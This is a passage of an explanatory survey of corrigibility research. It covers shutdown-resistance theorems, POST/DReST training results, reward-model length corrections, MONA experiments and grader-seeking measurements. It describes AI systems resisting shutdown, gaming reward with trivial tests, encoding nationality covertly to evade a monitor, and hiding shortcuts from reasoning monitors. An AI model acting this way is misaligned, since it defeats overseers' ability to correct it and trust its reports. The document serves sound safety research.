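The theorems concern an agent's preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down.

| Condition | In plain words | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
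| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by that | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to interfere with the button, only about the rest of the history | 1 |
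| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, it prefers one or likes them exactly equally | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It likes two histories equally if they have the same achievements at every step and the same shutdown time | 3 |
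| Patience | It will give up some achievement now for enough achievement later | 3 |

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Suppose that probability is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Better Chances implies that the agent will always try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will always try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

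An agent with no preference between short and long histories would be safe, but the Second Theorem shows that this lack of preference is rare. Thornley imagines an agent that can find zero to five facts in either a short history or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long history. Completeness means that the agent can lack a preference only if the two histories are exactly tied, and finding one more fact breaks any tie. Each short history can therefore tie with at most one long history, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

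The First Theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button, and the Third Theorem removes that assumption. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without facts as no better than shutdown. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would lose it tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown.

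### Which condition to break

Training an agent to dislike interfering with its button would violate one condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that this training would be reliable. The agent might learn to dislike only the methods of interference that came up in training, and a large enough gain might outweigh its dislike.

Thorstad objects that the condition assumes more than it seems to. A dog prefers to eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent that cares at all about people's wishes will see a difference between avoiding shutdown when no one has asked it to stop and avoiding it after someone has. A request is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. Thorstad argues that the theorem implies a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it.

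That criticism is fair when the theorem is used as evidence that future systems will resist shutdown. It matters less for offsets, which designers want because they can't be sure the agent has learned the right goals.

Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence. Suppose the best order on offer to the coffee robot is worth 15. The compensating payment makes shutdown worth 15 too, so the robot is indifferent between them. If someone then offers an order worth 20, shutdown also becomes worth 20, and the robot prefers shutdown to the order worth 15, even though the only change is the new offer. Thornley finds utility indifference promising but points to faults that Soares and colleagues had found in it.

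Thornley also considers making agents impatient. The more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is, and one that cared only about the next step would appear to be "flailing wildly". Hudson's method largely avoids this problem by including an estimate of all later rewards in the present one.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to violate Completeness by having Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

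"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley illustrates a gap in preferences with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint.

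A person would come to prefer the other option if the mint became bad enough, but a POST agent never forms a preference between the histories, however good or bad one of them becomes.

In practice, an agent can usually only change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time, not choose an exact length. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

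For example, an agent might have a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when its work would score 9. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this would lower the scores to 1 and 7 respectively. An ordinary agent writes the script because its expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. The script lowers both by 2 points, so the neutral agent doesn't write it.

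This works even if the agent's goal is a bad one. An agent that wants only paperclips would leave its shutdown time alone if changing it meant fewer paperclips at every trajectory length. Thornley therefore presents POST as a third line of defence, for cases where designers have failed to give an agent either the right goal or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

One objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences wouldn't keep them. Suppose someone with mint and chocolate chips swaps it for pistachio, then swaps the pistachio for plain mint. Each swap is acceptable on its own, but together they leave the person worse off. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can instead stick to a plan, refusing the second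 swap because of what it had at the start. Some philosophers call this irrational, but Thornley points out that designers only need it to be possible.

### Training an agent to vary its lifespan

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. To encourage random choice, Thornley's group uses a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same task many times in a row and can't remember how long its earlier attempts lasted. On attempt i, it receives

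λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, n is how many times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always gets the best score for the length it chooses. Its first attempt earns 1. On the second attempt, choosing the same length earns 0.9^½ ≈ 0.95, and switching earns 0.9^(−½) ≈ 1.05. Switching earns more, but the agent doesn't remember what it chose, so its best policy is to choose at random each time. Dividing by m prevents a longer history from earning more just because it allows a higher score.

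*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2024) tried this on simple agents that collected coins on small grids. The agents learned to vary how long they ran and to collect coins effectively for each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks on grids and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their language model results, so they reran those experiments with larger models and random ordering. Their online account, *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives the new figures from October 2026.

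On unfamiliar grids, the networks trained with DReST scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each of two lengths equally often. Networks with an ordinary reward scored 0. Unexpectedly, the DReST networks also collected 11% to 17% more of the value available for the length they had chosen than the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice prevented overfitting.

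The four language models were trained on written choices about when to shut down and how good their work would be. On new tasks, each scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, and they almost always chose the better work for a given length. The harder test used problems the models had not seen in training, like the one with the script. The table shows how often they gave something up to influence their shutdown time.

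| Model | Main test: ordinary reward | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

A neutral model would score 0% throughout. DReST moved every model closer to 0%, but all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in most cases on the main test. General randomness doesn't explain the change, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The models also continued to reject almost every action that lowered their expected score.

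In another check, an action affected when shutdown happened but also improved the work for at least one trajectory length without harming it for the other. The DReST models took this action 95% to 100% of the time. A neutral agent should do so, but by the same reasoning it would dismantle a shutdown button whose parts were useful to it. Carey found the same weakness in compensating payments.

### What neutrality costs

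Hudson objects that limiting preferences to histories of equal length can reduce performance. In Thorstad's example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five. If it can reach one coin in the shorter run and two in the longer one, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the POST agent would still press the button only half the time and would average 50.5.

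Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length the agent chose. They acknowledge that total score is closer to what people mean by "useful", but an agent that maximised total score would always choose the longer run, and so would have the preference they are trying to avoid.

Their closest reply is that the loss should be smaller outside the laboratory. A POST agent chooses at random only when it can control how long it runs before shutdown. If every action leaves some chance of each possible running time, the agent picks the action that works best across all of them. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. Some loss would still remain. For example, a neutral robot won't spend a minute plugging itself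 in if a flat battery counts as shutdown.

Hudson's other objection is that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose someone orders a robot to stop, and there is one chance in a thousand that the order fails. The robot has time for one more action: it can save its work, worth 1 if it stops, or prepare the next job, worth 5 if it carries on. Saving its work is worth 0.999 on average, and preparing the next job is worth 0.005. But a neutral agent ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, it values saving at ½ and preparing at 2½, so it prepares the next job even though it will almost certainly stop before doing it.

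The robot still won't give anything up to improve its one chance in a thousand, so the example shows bad planning rather than resistance. This is the same sort of mistake as the bad bets that Taylor's hidden die encourages. The bad planning could still be dangerous if the preparations did harm. Thornley's proposal is also meant only to produce agents that allow shutdown. It doesn't cover the wider requirements of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken shutdown button.

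Successor agents are another gap. A reply under Cullen and colleagues' online account concedes that a POST agent would build other agents if that looked good enough for every length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a training process that people could notice.

### Influence that nothing rewards

Neutrality and path-specific objectives both remove the reward for influence. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman pointed out in 2021 that the influence will continue if the content a user likes best also changes that user's views.

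For example, a recommender can show one of three posts each week. Its designers score each post by the clicks it would get from users who still had their original views, so the recommender gains nothing from changing their views.

| Post | Clicks from users with their original views | Chance of changing a user's views |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening tips | 0.50 | 0% |
| Balanced explainer | 0.59 | 0% |
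| Partisan essay | 0.60 | 20% |

The recommender chooses the partisan essay every time. After ten weeks, it has changed the views of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of its users. It has no instrumental control incentive on those views, because the essay would still score 0.60 if nobody's views had changed. By Ward and colleagues' test, the change is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

Choosing the explainer would prevent most of the harm and lose very few clicks. But an offset gives changes of view a weight of zero, so the agent would choose the essay for even a hundredth of a click more. A penalty of more than 0.05 clicks for each changed view would make the explainer the best choice. To set that penalty, the designers would have to decide how bad a change of view is, which is the judgement they hoped to avoid by treating views as delicate. If the essay changes people's minds through the same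 qualities that make it appealing, there may be no harmless post that is nearly as popular, and the penalty would then have to be much larger.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an impact incentive as an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether as a means to reward or only as a side effect. The recommender has an impact incentive on its users' views. A causal diagram can rule out an impact incentive if it has no path from the agent's decision to the variable. This is little help with a recommender, because what people read can always affect what they think.

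For a single decision, the tests in Carey's thesis rule out an incentive of either kind whenever the diagram alone is enough to rule it out. Causal models can also describe incentives that designers want. For instance, an agent has a response incentive if something affects its decision under every best policy, and a controllable agent should respond to its overseer's commands in this way.

The theory is less complete for agents that make several decisions. For these agents, it is hard to tell from a diagram even whether they would do worse without a particular observation. Carey's results are a step towards a general test for this. The thesis also relies on worked examples and includes no experiments with AI systems.

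### Is one summed reward the obstacle?

A penalty for changing people's views would go into the same total as the reward for clicks, so enough clicks could always outweigh it. In the workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) argues that this sort of trade-off is the underlying problem. Nayebi criticises common ways of training language models for combining every norm into one learned score, with no guarantee that obedience will count for more than the task.

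Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutting down gives zero reward forever, some catastrophes give a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the highest normal reward.

The result doesn't rule out the offsets described earlier. A compensating reward would make shutdown worth more than zero. An agent like Holtman's would gain nothing from rewiring, because it evaluates the future by its current reward function.

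Nayebi's alternative is to score the agent separately on five things, in order of importance:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for a person's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points if it changes the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
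4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing what could still happen on a range of other measures, again compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** This reward can't go above B or below −B.

The agent then maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on the lower-weighted scores can make up for acting without approval. With B at 1, for example, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 could satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval would then lose the agent 20 points and gain it at most 19 (12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task).

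Nayebi's solution also adds scores together, so addition isn't itself the obstacle. The solution works because the task reward has a limit that the designers know. DReST encourages preferences that no single number could represent, even though it also gives the agent a single number after each attempt.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible steps and only then maximises the task reward. If the scores or the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the error. But the agent must ask permission for every action, which could make it much less useful than an agent that only needs to stop when asked.

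The theorem for several decisions is much weaker than it appears, because it covers only agents that value reward at the next step less than one ninth as much as immediate reward, and later rewards far less. It requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for caution is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger still. The margin can therefore meet the requirement only if γ is below 1/9. The bound on the probability of failure also grows at least ninefold with each extra step.

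The guarantee for successor agents assumes that every new agent inherits the same five scores. Nayebi proves that if an attacker changes those scores, no general procedure can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, although people can check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps. Nayebi also says the framework isn't ready to use with current language models, because researchers would first have to find ways for the models to learn the five scores.

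## What happens when language models are trained with corrective terms?

The theorems about offsets describe agents that know their reward and maximise it. A language model starts with no reward function. Training shifts it towards whatever scored well in the last batch of answers, and what it ends up pursuing is an open question. Answer length is a good test of what a correction does under these conditions because it is easy to measure.

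Developers usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.533 between score and length in a standard reward model, and the best correction it tested only reduced this to 0.468. Language models learn to write longer answers to get higher scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled one model's average answer from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343.

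### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each token. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points per 100 tokens for length alone, and scores a 300-token answer 12 and a 200-token answer 11. Subtracting 2 points per 100 tokens removes the effect of length and leaves 12 − 6 = 6 and 11 − 4 = 7, so the shorter answer is better. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens is too large. If the longer answer had scored 14, it would be better by 8 to 7 with the effect of length removed, but the larger penalty would put it behind, with 14 − 12 = 2 against 11 − 8 = 3.

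Designers therefore need to know how much of the score comes from length, and each token may not add the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to learn the curve that relates length to score instead of assuming a straight line.

Other penalties compare each answer with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* scales each reward according to relative length. This kept the average answer at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The language model that judges this test may favor long answers, but that can't explain the rise, because the length barely changed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a released model trained with a bonus for relative brevity that averages zero across the attempts at each prompt. Verbosity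 fell by 30% without loss of accuracy. Most of the earlier growth in length was in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not receive, so a biased score was not the direct cause.

A second approach treats the total reward as a quality part plus a length part, as *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does. ODIN, an earlier method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), learns both parts and discards the length part before training the language model. This avoids having to choose a penalty, but it depends on a clean split, because ODIN also discards any thoroughness that ends up in the length part.

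The remaining approach is to estimate what an answer would have scored at a different length. *SERL* (2025) approximates this by counting only comparisons between answers of similar length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) constructs pairs of answers to compare. Some pairs differ in one real quality, such as accuracy, and train the reward model to be sensitive to it. Others differ only in ways that don't matter to the question and are labeled as ties in the training data.

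### Reward models that ignore a feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that true counterfactuals are hard to get, since nobody can say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. If changing an answer's length never changed its score, then under their causal assumptions scores would be statistically independent of length, so they train for that independence instead. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model during training for any difference in the distribution of scores between bins.

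The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A reward model that favoured long answers to half of all prompts and short answers to the rest could satisfy it.

It can also reject a perfect reward model. Wang and colleagues tested it on flattery, using data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. If a reward model gave every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, answers with the phrase would average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. The model would fail the test of independence even though it did not use the phrase to score answers. A conditional version avoids this by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

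| Result after training | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional correction | Conditional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers were flattering | 93% | 63% | 20% |
| Accuracy on business reviews that mention price | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention music | 74% | 88% | 56% |
| Implicit discrimination, average of three attributes | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |
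| Implicit discrimination by gender | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |

Wang and colleagues altered the review data so that a topic was correlated with positive ratings, and the model still had to judge the sentiment. In the length experiment, both versions won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

The results are mostly good, but the conditional version did badly on film reviews, and it increased gender discrimination while reducing average discrimination. Which version works better depends on the data, and to choose between them, designers would have to know beforehand how the unwanted feature came to be correlated with people's choices. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the two versions to later work.

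### A correction that moved the problem

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of a plain length penalty. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

The penalty shortened the average answer as intended, from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible rather than the training in general. Flattery didn't change significantly.

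A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the correction removes the reward for one feature and training then reinforces a correlated one more strongly.

Potential-based terms can't correct for length, because they add the same amount to every answer to a prompt, and a length correction has to treat long and short answers differently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover length corrections, and their designers have to find out by experiment what else the corrections change.

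Developers typically test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which can show that its scores no longer follow length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof holds the test set, reward model and correction fixed and varies only the language model that training starts from. Four starting models lead to four different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a substitution of one bias for another, and an overcorrection. Measurements on the fixed answers are identical in all four cases because the trained model didn't write those answers.

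Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction on five reward models, using it to pick the best of several answers. Across a whole set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a language model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured short answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had been for long or short answers. On maths problems, all five still favoured long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, after correction, the link between score and length grew from 0.369 to 0.441 in one reward model and didn't change significantly in three others.

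Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure both true quality and the other unwanted features in a model's answers before and after the correction. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and testing two or more starting models. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to certify a clean correction. Twelve found better answers after training but hadn't checked enough of the other features, and in five, quality fell in at least one setting. Even the full test can certify a correction only for the features that were measured.

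*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares trained models using both ordinary scores and scores adjusted for length, and repeats the comparison with a second judge. The paper's method beat other length corrections each time. This is good evidence that its lead didn't come from longer answers, but it doesn't rule out a shift towards overconfidence.

### Training each step on its own

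Length corrections correct for a feature that designers can identify. MONA, the myopic method described earlier in which foresight comes from an overseer's approval, is meant for plans that nobody has recognised as harmful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In each task, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step.

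In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but scored low on a hidden set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

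The second task was to decide on loans without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The designers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its summaries, writing favourably about Welsh applicants, whom it should accept, and doubtfully about English applicants with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance collapsed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the swap did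 not affect its performance.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still used its code. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The gain from a better decision at the second step was enough for the model to keep using the code without the monitor's penalty, and MONA removed that gain from the training of the first step.

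The third task took place on a small grid. An agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents trained to look far enough ahead pushed a block in front of the camera first, so they could score twice. A fully myopic agent with good approval scores pushed in one block and finished. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the myopic agent became less reliable, and looking a few steps ahead helped it. Looking further ahead also made blocking the camera more likely.

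Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision after reading it. The code came back because the frozen copy also responded to a doubtful tone. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, rather than its outcome.

This is also why MONA reduces performance. An agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have found such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They wrote in early 2025 that systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and that developers should rely on better monitoring first. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating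 within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

### Pressure on what the model writes

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for whatever survives. Google has since provided an example of this from a small training run that applied training pressure directly to the model's written reasoning.

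Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports on a training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

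If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. The 61% drop in telltale words would therefore greatly overstate the improvement in the model's behaviour. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly direct evidence that the training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less often.

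This differs from cancelling the gain. Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt passes a task's tests 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes them.

| Reward scheme | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass the tests, with a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pass hidden tests that the shortcut can't satisfy | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

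The penalty leaves the reward for an unmentioned shortcut at 1, just as a fine for disabling the coffee robot's button left the jammed door worth 8. The penalty also damages the evidence people would use to catch the problem. The hidden tests change the reward for the shortcut, so the model gains nothing by not mentioning it, and nobody has to read its reasoning to enforce the rule. Hidden tests are harder to provide because somebody has to write tests that no shortcut can satisfy, and a model may still find a shortcut the writer missed.

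### Models that try to please the grader

All of these corrections change the score and are meant to change the model's goals. But a model that shares the designers' goals behaves identically to one whose goal is to get whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

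Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and the users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each used the style. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users' or developers' preference would have a negative gap. Using two copies matters because a single copy might adopt the style just from reading so much about it.

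They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

The same held for honesty. In one test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

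To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the behaviour less deeply. The measure therefore seems sound. But the o3 result comes from one run without safety training, so it is weak evidence of how far released models share the tendency.

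In one respect, offsets suit a grader-seeking model well, because it resembles the agent in the theorems more closely than a model that has only picked up habits. But it responds to the reward it believes in. If the coffee robot believes that the reward for shutdown is 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 to it and disabling the button is worth 9. If it comes to believe that the reward for shutdown is only 4, leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so it disables the button, regardless of the reward the designers would actually have given. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that a compensating reward must use the agent's own beliefs therefore becomes a practical problem, since a few misleading documents might undo the offset.

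Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what the grader rewards, without changing the model's goals. Similarly, a length penalty could teach it that this grader rewards short answers, and an offset for shutdown could teach it that this grader rewards shutting down. The model might not apply either lesson when it thinks that nobody is grading it, or that a different grader is.

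Developers might also use a model's desire for reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a model things it wants that are easy to provide, possibly including reward itself, so that it has less to gain by taking power from its developers. This resembles a compensating reward, except that developers withhold it if they notice the model acting dangerously. A model that acts dangerously without being noticed would still get what it wants, so it still has an incentive to hide such behavior, as it did with the unmentioned shortcut.
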